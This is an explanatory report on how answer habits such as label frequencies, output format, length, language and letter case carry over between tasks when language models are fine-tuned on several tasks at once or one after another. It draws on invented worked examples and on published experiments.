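# How behaviour learned on one task leaks into others during multi-task fine-tuning of language models

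## Multi-task fine-tuning and what an output prior is

Multi-task fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on examples of many kinds of task at once, such as sentiment labelling, arithmetic, programming and open conversation. Before fine-tuning, the model has learned from a very large body of general writing to assign probabilities to the next piece of text. Fine-tuning trains it to answer requests, but the model also learns which answers are common for each kind of question. It may learn, for example, that the answer to one kind is mostly "No" and the answer to another is a block of code. These habits can carry over to tasks other than the ones they were learned on. Models trained on Tülu 3, an openly published collection of fine-tuning data, learned to rebut the user on some tasks and then did so on others.

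### One set of weights for every task

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts paired with the answers the model should give. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in the answer the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the training loss adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = − Σ log p(answer token | everything before it)

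*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of open fine-tuning datasets, gives the loss in this form and masks the prompt so that only answer tokens count. After each batch, training adjusts every trainable weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the reference answer, not on how the model arrives at that probability. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) warns that giving answer tokens full weight in the loss can lead a model to overfit response patterns that are common in the data.

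The training mixture is the combined set of datasets, and a task category is a group of examples in it that involve the same kind of work. Real mixtures are large, and their categories differ widely in size. The mixture used to train the Instruct models in *Olmo 3* (2025), a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, contains 2,152,112 prompts. About 329,000 concern coding, 270,000 mathematics and 110,000 safety, and another 302,406 come from logged conversations with real users.

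Developers usually shuffle the datasets together, mainly so that the model does not forget one while it trains on the next. Koh, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *mSFT*, write the resulting update as a weighted sum of the changes that would reduce each dataset's own loss. The procedure does not reserve any of the model's parameters for a particular category. The model can identify the kind of task only from the wording of the prompt, so an adjustment that suits one category also affects any other whose prompts the model treats the same way.

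Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute, so experimenters often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A. The model then computes with W₀ + cBA, where c is a fixed scaling factor, and training changes only A and B. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) gives a figure of about 37.7 million trained numbers for GPT-3, equal to roughly 0.02% of the model's 175 billion weights. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA shifts a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does. A LoRA experiment may therefore understate the habits that full fine-tuning would instil.

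Training also involves chance. The random seed is the number from which the software generates a run's random elements, chiefly the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that under LoRA, A starts with random values, which the seed determines, and B starts at zero, so the model is initially equivalent to the original. Two runs on identical data with different seeds end with different weights, so a difference between two single runs may be due to chance.

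### The output prior

The output prior of a category is how likely the model is to give each output for that kind of prompt, averaged over the particular inputs. For a category k with n inputs:

q(y | k) = (1/n) Σ p(y | x), summed over the inputs x in k

*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan et al., 2023) uses the same average to estimate how far a prompt biases a model towards certain labels. The formula works as it stands for short labels, but no single long answer has a meaningful probability. For long answers, y therefore has to stand for a type of output, such as "longer than 200 words" or "contains code", and the practical way to estimate q is to generate answers and count how many are of that type.

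A simple calculation suggests why SFT teaches the prior so readily. Suppose 90% of the answers in a category are "No" and 10% are "Yes", and the model cannot yet use the inputs to tell which is right. If it gives each answer a probability of 0.5, its average loss on that word is ln 2, or 0.69. If it gives "No" a probability of 0.9, the loss drops to 0.33, the lowest any constant guess can reach. The model can therefore remove more than half the loss by making the same adjustment for every input, before it has learned to judge a single case. This is fine within the category, where a well-trained model should say "No" about nine times in ten.

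A model's average label probabilities can differ from the answers it gives. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) measured label bias in ten language models on 279 classification tasks. They point out that a model with an average lean of only 55% to 45% can give the same answer every time, if the favoured label is always slightly ahead and the model always outputs the likelier label. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) relies on this link between prior and output. It studies a model that accepts or rejects items according to whether "Yes" or "No" is likelier, so a shift in the label prior directly changes the acceptance rate. The shift there comes from examples in the prompt, with no training involved. Counting outputs is therefore the safer way to find out what users would see, and the definition of a leak below is based on output counts.

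### Defining a leak

Let s be a source category that teaches some output habit, and t a target category where nobody wants it. Train one model on the full mixture and another on the mixture without s. Then give both models the same inputs from t and count how often the habit appears:

leak(s → t) = rate of the habit on t with s in the mixture − rate with s left out

The second model is necessary because a model may have had the habit before fine-tuning or picked it up elsewhere. The *Olmo 3* report mentions that Rnj-1 Instruct, a model from Essential AI, wrote code even in reply to chat and safety prompts. That looks very much like a leak from coding data, but the observation covers only one of the two models needed for the comparison. We can only guess how a version of Rnj-1 trained on less code would behave.

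The effect of leaving out s also depends on what replaces it, since removing s alone shrinks the mixture. In *A helps B while B hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) keep every run at 6,000 examples, so dropping one task type means adding more of the others, and they measure a source's effect relative to an average replacement. Removing a dataset can also change how long the others should train. Koh and colleagues trained on ten equal datasets until one began to overfit, then continued with and without it. Dropping it moved the best stopping point for the other nine by an average of 0.91 epochs (full passes through the data). Some of the effect that an ablation (retraining with one ingredient removed) measures for s may therefore come from training on the target category for too long or too short a time.

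The leak also depends on whether the target task t has its own examples in the mixture. If it does, training on them counteracts the behaviour learned from other tasks at every step, and the leak is whatever remains. Siboni and Rostami deliberately withhold the target task, which shows the effect of the source tasks more clearly but removes a correction that a production mixture would often include.

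### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A mixture includes a fact-checking category, where each prompt states a claim and asks whether it is true. 90% of the answers are "No" because the dataset's builders collected mostly false claims. The mixture also includes a reading category, where each prompt gives a passage and a yes/no question about it. The reading test has 1,000 questions, and the correct answer is "Yes" for half of them and "No" for the other half. The model's average score on the eight other categories stays at 80% throughout, and all ten tests are the same size.

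| Invented results | Without fact-checking data | With fact-checking data |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: "No" given where "Yes" was right (of 500) | 50 | 120 |
| Reading: "Yes" given where "No" was right (of 500) | 50 | 10 |
| Reading: share of answers that are "No" | 50% | 61% |
| Reading accuracy | 90% | 87% |
| Fact-checking accuracy | 70% | 88% |
| Accuracy over all ten categories | 80.0% | 81.5% |

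The leak is 11 percentage points. A developer who looks only at the bottom row sees an improvement and ships the model. The three-point drop in reading accuracy is a faint warning, but it could just as well mean that the model reads slightly worse. The two error rows rule out that explanation, because worse reading should produce more mistakes of both kinds. Here, false "No" answers have more than doubled and false "Yes" answers have nearly vanished.

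Accuracy can even rise when the habit leaks. Suppose the reading test had 800 "No" questions and 200 "Yes" questions, with the same error rates as before. With the fact-checking data, the model gets 24% of "Yes" questions and 2% of "No" questions wrong, and without it, 10% of each. The leak would still be about nine points, but reading accuracy would rise from 90% to 93.6%, because the model answers "No" more often and most of the correct answers are "No".

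In an idealised picture, the habit multiplies the odds of "No" by a constant, which is at most nine, the value if the whole 90/10 prior carries over. At that value, a question on which the model was 95% sure of "Yes" would fall to 68% and keep its answer, while one at 80% would fall to 31% and change to "No". The errors are therefore concentrated on questions where the passage left the model in some doubt, and a casual check of easy cases will miss them. The calibration method of Zhou and colleagues roughly reverses this effect by estimating the average lean towards each label and removing it from the score before the model chooses.

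A confusion matrix, which is a table of correct answers against the model's answers, shows the same thing in real data. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small open model on one dataset at a time and tested each version on shop reviews labelled positive, neutral or negative. The version trained on film reviews and the version trained to detect toxic text had similar scores, 85.6% and 83.9%, but their confusion matrices show that the toxicity-trained version chose "neutral" more often.

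Reif and Schwartz summarise such a table with one number, the standard deviation of accuracy across the right answers divided by overall accuracy. In the invented example it rises from 0 to 0.13. Their Llama-2 models scored 0.6 or more with either two worked examples or none in the prompt, so the invented case is mild. Reif and Schwartz also measured how far the model's average probabilities were from uniform, and the two measures often disagreed. Fine-tuning the Llama-2 models on instructions evened out accuracy across labels but often moved the average probabilities further from uniform, so a single bias score can miss a leak, as a single accuracy score can.

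### Forgetting, negative transfer and contamination

Forgetting is the loss of a skill because later training overwrote the weights behind it. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026), for instance, explains capability loss after SFT by interference between the internal features that different tasks use. A leak adds a habit and may leave the skill intact. Rnj-1 may again be an example. The Olmo team measured 16.1 on a set of competition mathematics problems where Essential AI reported 43.3. It attributed the gap to the model's habit of writing code, which the team's test set-up does not run for such tasks. The model could apparently still do the mathematics, but it answered in a form the test could not credit.

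The remedy for forgetting may not work for a leak either. Shuffling the datasets together helps against forgetting. Across six models and ten benchmarks, Koh and colleagues got an average accuracy of 61.9% from shuffled training and 59.7% from training on the datasets one after another. Shuffling would not obviously stop a leak, because it puts the source and target tasks into the same updates.

Negative transfer is the broader term for any drop in performance on one task caused by training on another. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard measure, which is the target error with the source data minus the target error without it. A leak is defined by the same kind of subtraction, but it uses counts of a given type of output instead of errors. In the invented test with 800 "No" questions, the leak is positive but the negative transfer is below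 zero, meaning the source data reduced the error.

Accuracy can also fall without behaviour leaking from another task, or at least accuracy scores alone can't rule this out. When the Olmo team added safety data to a base mixture, a coding score fell from 23.2 to 14.0. Siboni and Rostami found that replacing an average source with critiques of research methods cut a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on multi-step questions by 9.7 points. Both are clear cases of negative transfer, which Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) call the "seesaw effect" in *DPI*. Neither result shows what the models produced instead of the right answers. Siboni and Rostami use an automatic similarity score to mark open answers correct when they are close enough in meaning to a reference text, so both wrong answers and answers that had drifted into the style of a critique could have lowered the accuracy figure.

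Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's own test questions in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchleaking" and refers to leaked examples, but in this report a leak means that training on one task changes how a model answers questions it has never seen. A contaminated model has learned specific content, which inflates its score on particular questions. One base model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, could write out 96% of the problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval together with their reference solutions, and its score there drops from 100 to 3.7 if those problems earn no credit.

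Filtering training data for test-set contamination does not prevent this leak. *Olmo 3* describes a filter that discards training data that contains at least half of a test item's eight-token sequences. A fact-checking dataset with 90% "No" answers would pass that filter if its claims did not overlap with the test items.

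## Experiments that train on one task and test on others

The simplest way to look for a leak is to fine-tune a model on a single dataset, give it prompts from unrelated tasks and count the kinds of output it produces. Because there is no other fine-tuning data, any new habit must come from that dataset or from fine-tuning itself. *Delta Activations* (2025) includes a very small version of this test. It fine-tunes copies of Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, code or medicine, then gives each one an empty template that asks for a response but contains no task. Most replies were generic, but occasionally the mathematics model replied that the number 40 was the output, and the coding model began a function to check whether a number is prime. Because the prompt contained no task, little besides the output prior could shape the reply.

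### True or false, whatever the question

In *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of mT5, a multilingual model, on a dataset called RTE. Each RTE example asks whether one sentence implies another, and the model answers "True" or "False". During training they tested the model on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions. Each test prompt included a worked example to show the kind of answer expected. After 300 training steps, about 90% of the model's answers to the trivia questions were "True" or "False". On English-to-German translation prompts, the share passed 99% after 500 steps. RTE has only 2,490 training examples and each step used 64, so 300 steps amount to nearly eight passes through the dataset.

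Wang and colleagues call this format specialization. In their term, "format" means whatever a task's outputs have in common, such as length, language, punctuation or a fixed set of labels. Consistent with this, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 17.58% to 0.15%, and the scores for translation and summarising fell to zero. The two test tasks without such a drop, CB and WiC, also take "True" and "False" as answers, and accuracy on CB rose from 46% to 73%.

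When the same team trained mT5 on OpenbookQA instead, where the answer is a letter from A to D, accuracy on CB and WiC also dropped to zero. WiC has only two possible answers, so random guessing would get about half of them right. A score of zero means that the model had stopped giving either answer. A model can also carry over the language of its answers. After training on English-to-French translation, mT5 responded in French when asked for German or for a summary of an English how-to article.

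Wang and colleagues also tested when the model learns the format. They shuffled the RTE labels, which keeps the words "True" and "False" and how often each occurs but removes any connection between the labels and the sentences. They compared the weight changes computed from the shuffled data with those computed from the real data, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was close to 1 at the first step and about 0.2 by step 400. Training on the real data was therefore almost the same at first as training on the output prior alone, which is roughly what we would expect from the loss calculation in the previous section.

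How far the habit spreads depends on the model. Training on French translation cut mT5's accuracy on TriviaQA from 17.58% to 0.03%, but PaLM 8B, which has a different design, only fell from 44.69% to 37.09%. PaLM's German translation declined much more, from 23.85 to 3.77 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. PaLM's results make sense if the French habit spread mainly to prompts that resembled the training prompts.

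Models that take images show something similar. Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, on one image-labelling dataset at a time (*Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*). A little fine-tuning improved its accuracy on the other datasets, but with more, the model began to ignore the question and produce text related to the dataset it had been tuned on.

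### Labels in place of text

In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how training on labelling tasks affects writing tasks, and the reverse. They fine-tuned each version of Llama-2-7B on one of five tasks. Three ask for a label (sentiment, paraphrase detection and inference between sentences), and two ask for a piece of writing (a summary or a question). The versions trained on labels scored almost nothing on the writing tasks, and when the researchers read the outputs, they found mostly labels.

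Yang and colleagues suspected that the prompts were causing the problem. Every training prompt opened with the same three hash signs, so the model might have mistaken a summary request for another review to classify. When they rewrote the test prompts as ordinary sentences, the model trained on Amazon reviews began to produce summaries but still failed to write questions. Similar-looking prompts therefore seem to be only part of the cause.

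In the other direction, training on writing mostly did not harm classification. Sun and Dredze (2024) measured this asymmetry in *Amuro & Char*, using an adapted set of the same datasets and updating every weight of the model. Across checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B, training on classification cut scores on writing tasks by 61.4% on average, while training on writing changed classification scores by 0.3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

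Writing tasks may still leave habits behind, since neither accuracy figure shows what the models would have written in reply to a classification prompt. Both teams scored classification by comparing the model's probabilities for the permitted labels and taking the highest, so a model that would have written a paragraph is still assigned a label. Sun and Dredze also point out that OLMo-1B was guessing on the classification tasks to begin with, and so had little accuracy to lose.

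In *CLSGen*, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attached a small classifier to a language model and trained the two together to output a probability, without ever training the model to write a label. After the eleventh pass through the data, the model could hardly write at all and produced strings of meaningless word fragments. This was forgetting rather than leakage, because the training targets contained no label words and so gave the model no label habit to carry over.

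### A table of sources and targets

The changes in output in these experiments are often obvious. Krishna and colleagues looked for subtler effects by testing many pairs of datasets. They trained a separate rank-64 LoRA adapter for the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on each of nine datasets, using 10,000 examples from each. They tested every version on every task, normally with 2,000 examples, and used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to judge whether each answer matched the correct one. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the ten target tasks.

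| Trained on | GSM8K (maths problems) | PAWS (paraphrase) | Flipkart (shop reviews) | Amazon (star ratings) | IMDB (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 9.78 | 46.30 | 63.55 | 31.80 | 51.45 |
| MetaMath (maths problems) | 44.96 | 44.55 | 46.10 | 21.60 | 49.65 |
| Goat (arithmetic) | 13.42 | 44.55 | 57.85 | 25.45 | 53.00 |
| Magicoder (code) | 19.18 | 45.70 | 70.90 | 28.10 | 51.15 |
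| PAWS | 8.57 | 70.05 | 12.10 | 21.85 | 46.80 |
| MNLI (sentence inference) | 9.33 | 57.65 | 5.85 | 37.70 | 53.50 |
| Toxicity detection | 12.66 | 56.35 | 83.90 | 32.80 | 51.00 |
| Flipkart | 14.59 | 55.55 | 92.65 | 38.70 | 77.15 |
| Amazon | 12.97 | 55.45 | 39.95 | 61.25 | 69.05 |
| IMDB | 12.78 | 55.40 | 85.55 | 31.40 | 91.45 |

The Flipkart column shows the largest changes in accuracy. The original model gets 63.55% of these reviews right, the version trained on MNLI gets 5.85% and the version trained on PAWS gets 12.10%. The task is not hard, since a smaller Llama model with three worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning scored 90.95%. About 81% of the reviews are positive, so calling every review positive would score about the same. To score 5.85%, the MNLI version must have got at least nine in ten of the positive reviews wrong. Random guessing among three labels would do far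 better, which suggests that its errors are systematic.

One possible explanation is that the label codes conflict. Flipkart uses 0 for positive, 1 for neutral and 2 for negative, while MNLI uses 0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. If the MNLI version kept outputting 1, it would label every Flipkart review neutral. It would do the same if it had learned to favour the word "neutral", which is in both label sets. About 4.9% of the reviews are neutral, close to the version's score of 5.85%. (Yang and colleagues gave their tasks labels with no words in common to avoid this kind of confusion.) The PAWS version's score of 12.10% is similarly close to the 13.9% of reviews that are negative, but PAWS has only two labels, so it is less clear why that version would keep outputting 2.

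The IMDB version scored 85.55%, which counts against the collision theory. IMDB codes negative as 0 and positive as 1. A model that carried those codes over unchanged would mark good Flipkart reviews as neutral and bad ones as positive, and would get nearly everything wrong.

It is also possible that the MNLI and PAWS versions gave answers that are not Flipkart labels, such as "entailment". The judge was given only the correct answer and the model's answer, so it would have marked these wrong. Counting the answers by label would show whether this happened, but Krishna and colleagues report such counts on Flipkart only for the IMDB and toxicity versions. The two low scores are therefore clear negative transfer and very probably a leak, though nobody has identified the habit that leaked.

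The PAWS column seems to show a clearer case of a model giving everything the same label. The MetaMath and Goat versions both score exactly 44.55%, and the Amazon version scores 55.45%, which is 100% minus their score. This would happen if the first two gave one label to every pair of sentences and the Amazon version always gave the other. Krishna and colleagues describe PAWS as evenly split between its labels, which doesn't fit this reading unless the test sample was uneven. If this reading is right, the Amazon version's nine-point gain over the original model has little to do with recognising paraphrases.

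The high scores on Flipkart are similarly suspect. Krishna and colleagues count the models fine-tuned on toxicity and IMDB as examples of positive transfer from one classification task to another. Both score well above the original model, but only a few points above a model that always answers "positive".

### Changing the label balance

Most of the table compares datasets that differ in many ways at once. To isolate the effect of label frequency, Krishna and colleagues raised the share of negative reviews in the Flipkart training data from around 20% to 50%. They trained a new adapter on this balanced data and compared it with the original adapter on other tasks. On IMDB, where half the reviews are positive, the original adapter scored 77.15% and the new one 57.80%. The new adapter also answered "negative" more often, which is the direction an output-prior leak predicts after training on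 a larger share of negative reviews.

But the version trained on imbalanced data leaned towards "negative" on IMDB too, although about four in five of its training reviews were positive. If the model had only carried over the label frequencies, it should have leaned towards "positive". Krishna and colleagues suggest that it learned to use length as a shortcut. Negative reviews on Flipkart tend to be longer than positive ones, so the model may have learned to treat any long review as negative, whereas length is a poor predictor of sentiment on IMDB. Adding negative reviews would both strengthen this shortcut and make the label more frequent, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Repeating it with positive and negative reviews of matched length would separate them.

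The other half of the test, on toxicity detection, provides even weaker evidence. The imbalanced version scored 39.10% and the balanced one 50.05%, which Krishna and colleagues take as a sign that balanced labels may help on some targets. But half of the toxicity examples are toxic, so random guessing would score about 50%. The paper's main results table also gives 49.10% for the imbalanced version, not 39.10%. If that figure is correct, the gap is about one point.

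Label balance can also matter when the task stays the same and only the source of the prompts changes. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models to sort prompts into safe and unsafe. The trained models flagged 27–66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful as unsafe, against 2–3% for an eight-billion-parameter model that was only prompted. Alderete and colleagues name label balance as a possible contributor, since repeated examples had raised the unsafe share of the training data to 59.1%, against 52.8% in the test set. It can hardly be the main contributor, because in the idealised odds picture from the previous section this difference multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 1.3, which would change the verdict only on prompts where the model was already close to undecided.

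### Answer length and gains in mathematics

Answer length carried over as well. After training on code, the model wrote mathematics answers that were between its earlier answers and the code data in length. Training on star ratings left the length of its mathematics answers roughly unchanged. The version trained to classify toxicity wrote much longer answers than the other versions trained on classification. The length of its training answers can't have been the cause, because those answers were labels.

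Training on code raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, by 9.40 points, but training on Goat, an arithmetic dataset, raised it by only 3.64. Krishna and colleagues explain the difference by answer length. Answers in Goat are very short, while those in the code data are about as long as a worked solution. This explanation is plausible, since a model that has learned to answer in a few characters has no room to write out the steps. But code differs from arithmetic in much more than length, and none of these experiments changed length alone.

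Some classification data also helped with GSM8K. Flipkart training raised the score from 9.78% to 14.59%, and Amazon, IMDB and toxicity training each raised it by about three points. PAWS and MNLI training lowered it slightly. Similarity to the mathematics data did not predict these effects, since MNLI's text is close to it in meaning and Flipkart's style is very different. Krishna and colleagues attribute the gains to a better grasp of sentence structure, such as which number a verb applies to. They also mention that the tuned models were less likely to stop before finishing a solution, which seems more like an output habit than a skill.

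These gains are smaller when measured against the other fine-tuned versions than against the original model, which had never been trained to answer requests. The eight versions not trained on MetaMath, which teaches the kind of problem GSM8K tests, average 12.9% on GSM8K. The Amazon, IMDB and toxicity versions are all within 0.3 points of that average, so their gains may be no more than what this model gets from almost any fine-tuning. The Flipkart version scored about two points above the average of the other seven, and the code version about seven points above. The fall on Flipkart is still large by the same comparison. The MNLI version scored 5.85% there, while the seven other versions not trained on Flipkart averaged 56.6%.

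### How far to trust the numbers

Krishna and colleagues report no repeat runs with different random seeds, so each cell of the table should be read as the result of a single run. Alderete and colleagues cite a simulation by Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) in which comparing one run against another showed a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real improvements. A fall of 58 points is unlikely to be due to the seed, but a gain of three points might be.

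Krishna and colleagues also report conflicting scores for what appears to be the same model, trained on correctly labelled Amazon reviews. As the baseline in a separate test of deliberately wrong labels, it scores 15.85% on Flipkart, 48.65% on IMDB and 3.34% on GSM8K, but in the main results it scores 39.95%, 69.05% and 12.97%. Either the set-up differed in some unstated way or two runs came out very differently. The test seemed to show that wrong labels do no more harm than right ones, but it is safer to set that result aside because the baseline is in doubt.

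Krishna and colleagues' whole table also comes from one small model, and its particular pairs may not carry over to other models, even if the general phenomenon does. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) trained ten base models on each of ten datasets, with 1,000 examples per dataset, and found that the effects of a dataset were highly specific to the model. Two datasets that complemented each other in one model could conflict in another. Some effects did hold for most of the models. Training on FLAN, a collection of older language tasks with mostly short answers, lowered scores on most benchmarks. This could be because a habit of answering briefly had spread, but that is only a guess, since Harada and colleagues measured benchmark scores and did not count types of output. In a 12-by-12 table of harmful answers in *Examining the Impact of Data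 and Training Methods* (2026), transfer was strongest between prompts asking for the same type of task, and this held across three models.

### When the target has training data of its own

Training on one dataset doesn't penalise the model for spreading a habit to other kinds of prompt, because no other kind appears in training. If every training answer is "True" or "False", making those words more likely after any prompt lowers the loss as much as making them more likely only after RTE prompts. In a mixture, the target task's own examples correct this, and the model does best by learning a separate prior for each category, provided that it can tell the categories apart from their prompts. A single-task experiment can therefore show that a habit can spread, but not how much of it would remain after this correction.

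Wang and colleagues trained mT5 on a mixture of RTE and English-to-French translation while testing a two-stage remedy for format specialization. With ordinary fine-tuning on this mixture, the model scored 90.25% on RTE and 41.34 BLEU on French translation, each within two points of its score when trained on that task alone. Training on RTE alone had reduced scores for translation into German and Romanian to zero, so the translation examples in the mixture evidently kept the model from giving true/false answers when asked to translate into French.

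Adding the second task also preserved much of the model's performance on some tasks it was not trained on. Accuracy on TriviaQA was 0.15% after training on RTE alone and 15.76% after training on the mixture, close to the pretrained model's 17.58%. Scores on other tasks stayed far below the pretrained model's. German translation scored 0.88 BLEU, down from 3.97, and one of the two summarising tasks scored 0.44, down from 6.41, on a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. The model may have been answering these prompts in French, as it did after training on French alone, but Wang and colleagues do not report output counts for the mixture.

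RTE and French translation are also very easy to tell apart. Two sets of yes/no questions, like the invented fact-checking and reading categories, would be harder to distinguish because the prompts look alike and the same words are valid answers to both.

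## Experiments that train on tasks one after another

In sequential instruction tuning, researchers train a model on one task, then on a second, and so on, usually without showing it the earlier data again. After each stage they retest every task the model has already learned. The target task therefore has training data of its own, but that data no longer corrects the model once the next task begins. This makes format habits easy to see. The model has already shown that it can answer the earlier task in the right form, so if the form changes during a later stage, that stage must have changed it. The leak becomes a difference between two checkpoints of one run:

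leak(s → t) = rate of the habit on t just after training on s − rate just before

Most of this work uses models that read images as well as text. In the benchmark *CoIN* (2024), a model is trained on eight tasks in this order: ScienceQA (multiple-choice science questions), TextVQA (questions about text in pictures), ImageNet (naming the object in a photograph), GQA and VizWiz (general questions about images), a grounding task (giving the coordinates of a box around an object), VQAv2 (more general questions) and OCR-VQA (reading text again). The prompts specify the form of the answer, such as the letter of an option for ScienceQA and a single word or phrase for TextVQA. Even so, after the last stage LLaVA answered a ScienceQA question with "New Hampshire" instead of "B", the letter of that option.

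### The right answer in the wrong form

*SEFE* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2025) calls this superficial forgetting, meaning that the answer style of a later task has kept the model from answering in the form the task requires. In essential forgetting, the form is correct but the content is wrong, such as "C" where "B" was right. The New Hampshire answer is a mild case of superficial forgetting, since a person can still see that the model knew the answer. In other cases, the model answered multiple-choice questions with box coordinates after the grounding task, or gave the ImageNet category "Maillot" when a TextVQA question required a number. These replies don't show whether the model knew the answer, so the paper's definition of superficial forgetting doesn't assume that the knowledge survives.

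The distinction between the two categories works for leaked habits that break a format, but not for those that favour one valid answer over another. If training on a later task made a model answer "No" too often to yes/no questions, each wrong "No" would still be in the correct form and would count as essential forgetting.

To measure how much forgetting is only a matter of style, Chen and colleagues scored each answer twice, once by exact match with the reference answer and once by having another language model, Qwen1.5-32B, judge whether it showed the right knowledge. The table gives both scores, in percent, after all eight stages, for versions of LLaVA-1.5 trained with full fine-tuning and with LoRA. The last row is the average fall in score since each task was learned.

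| Task, in training order | Full: exact | Full: judged | LoRA: exact | LoRA: judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 2.95 | 73.46 | 54.05 | 74.11 |
| TextVQA | 36.38 | 57.61 | 44.63 | 62.59 |
| ImageNet | 52.35 | 81.79 | 41.25 | 64.21 |
| GQA | 46.40 | 59.30 | 47.55 | 61.50 |
| VizWiz | 33.90 | 45.97 | 20.80 | 38.14 |
| Grounding | 0.00 | 77.75 | 0.85 | 43.32 |
| VQAv2 | 61.65 | 71.84 | 59.30 | 69.64 |
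| OCR-VQA | 50.00 | 70.64 | 64.30 | 80.47 |
| Average forgetting | 30.42 | 8.65 | 28.62 | 16.74 |

The most striking row is ScienceQA, where the fully fine-tuned model has lost nearly all its accuracy by exact match but scores 73.46% with the judge, almost the same as the LoRA model. The two models seem to have similar science knowledge, but they differ by 51 points in how often they answer in the required form. This fits the earlier suggestion that LoRA experiments may understate the habits that full fine-tuning instils.

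The last row attributes about 72% of the apparent forgetting under full fine-tuning and 42% under LoRA to style, but these figures depend on a lenient judge. OCR-VQA was the final task, so no later task could have disturbed its answer style, yet its judged scores are 16 to 21 points above its exact-match scores. In an example from *CoIN*, the judge gave a knowledge score of 8 to the answer "Car" when the correct label was "Pickup". For the earlier tasks other than ScienceQA and grounding, the gaps between judged and exact-match scores range from 10 to 29 points, and the judge's leniency could explain much of each. The fully fine-tuned model's 70-point gap on ScienceQA is far too large for leniency to explain much of it.

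The judged grounding score of 77.75% is not credible either. The judge is a text-only model, and Chen and colleagues admit that it often gives high scores to unreliable or irrelevant answers. Another fully fine-tuned model, trained with their remedy of more varied answer styles, also scored zero on grounding by exact match, but the judge gave it only 9.10%. If we give the final models no credit for grounding, the share of forgetting due to style falls to about 40% under full fine-tuning and 23% under LoRA. Style still accounts for a substantial part of the loss on this benchmark, but the share depends heavily on the judge.

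### Capital letters

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SAME*, found a format habit that involved only letter case. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on the same eight tasks in the same order. Their baseline model contains several LoRA adapters, called experts, and a small router that sets how much each expert contributes to an answer. They tested it on ScienceQA after every stage and plotted the accuracy. Most of the values aren't printed, but some can be determined from other figures in the paper.

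| ScienceQA tested after | Answer style of the task just learned | ScienceQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (stage 1) | Capital letter | 73.9% |
| TextVQA (stage 2) | Mostly lower case | Sharp fall, to 29.4% at most |
| ImageNet (stage 3) | Often capitalized | Rebound |
| VizWiz (stage 5) | Mostly lower case | Second sharp fall |
| OCR-VQA (stage 8) | Not described | 62.0% |

The first value is the final accuracy plus the reported net loss of 11.91 points. The upper limit for stage 2 comes from an error analysis. After training on TextVQA, the scorer rejected 70.6% of the model's answers only because of their case, such as "a" in place of "A". One passage describes the 70.6% as a share of the correct answers only, but the limit holds either way. If it is a share of all answers, a scorer that ignored case would have given the model at least 70.6%, about three points less than it scored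 straight after the science training, and almost none of the fall would be lost knowledge.

The rebound after ImageNet is the best evidence that the problem was format. If TextVQA had erased the model's ability to answer science questions, ImageNet probably would not have restored it, because ImageNet training consists of naming what is in photographs and includes no science questions. But ImageNet labels often begin with a capital, as in "Golden retriever", so training on them makes capitals more likely again. The second fall, after the mostly lower-case answers of VizWiz, fits the same explanation.

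A direct test would be to put the ImageNet labels in lower case and see whether the rebound disappears. Xie and colleagues do not report doing this, but they did change the order of the tasks. With ScienceQA still first and TextVQA moved to the end, straight after VizWiz, the baseline finished with 0% on ScienceQA instead of 62.0%. They classify 72.5% of those answers as correct in meaning but wrongly written in lower case. Their example is "july" in place of "A", so the model was giving the text of the option instead of its letter, as in the New Hampshire example, and writing it in TextVQA's usual lower case.

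The router does not seem to be the cause. After each later stage, Xie and colleagues retrained only the router on ScienceQA data and left the experts unchanged. Accuracy still did not recover, and it fell most after TextVQA and VizWiz, the two stages with mostly lower-case answers. They conclude that the experts had lost their original function. Given the error analysis, much of what the experts lost may have been the tendency to write a capital letter.

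ImageNet training did not always help with ScienceQA. Chen and colleagues show a LoRA model that answered science questions with "Cucumber", an ImageNet category, after the ImageNet stage. These were selected examples from a differently built model, so they don't contradict the overall rebound. They suggest that a model can pick up both capital letters and vocabulary from a single dataset, and that the capital letters can raise its score on another task while the vocabulary lowers it.

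### Changing the format and keeping the content

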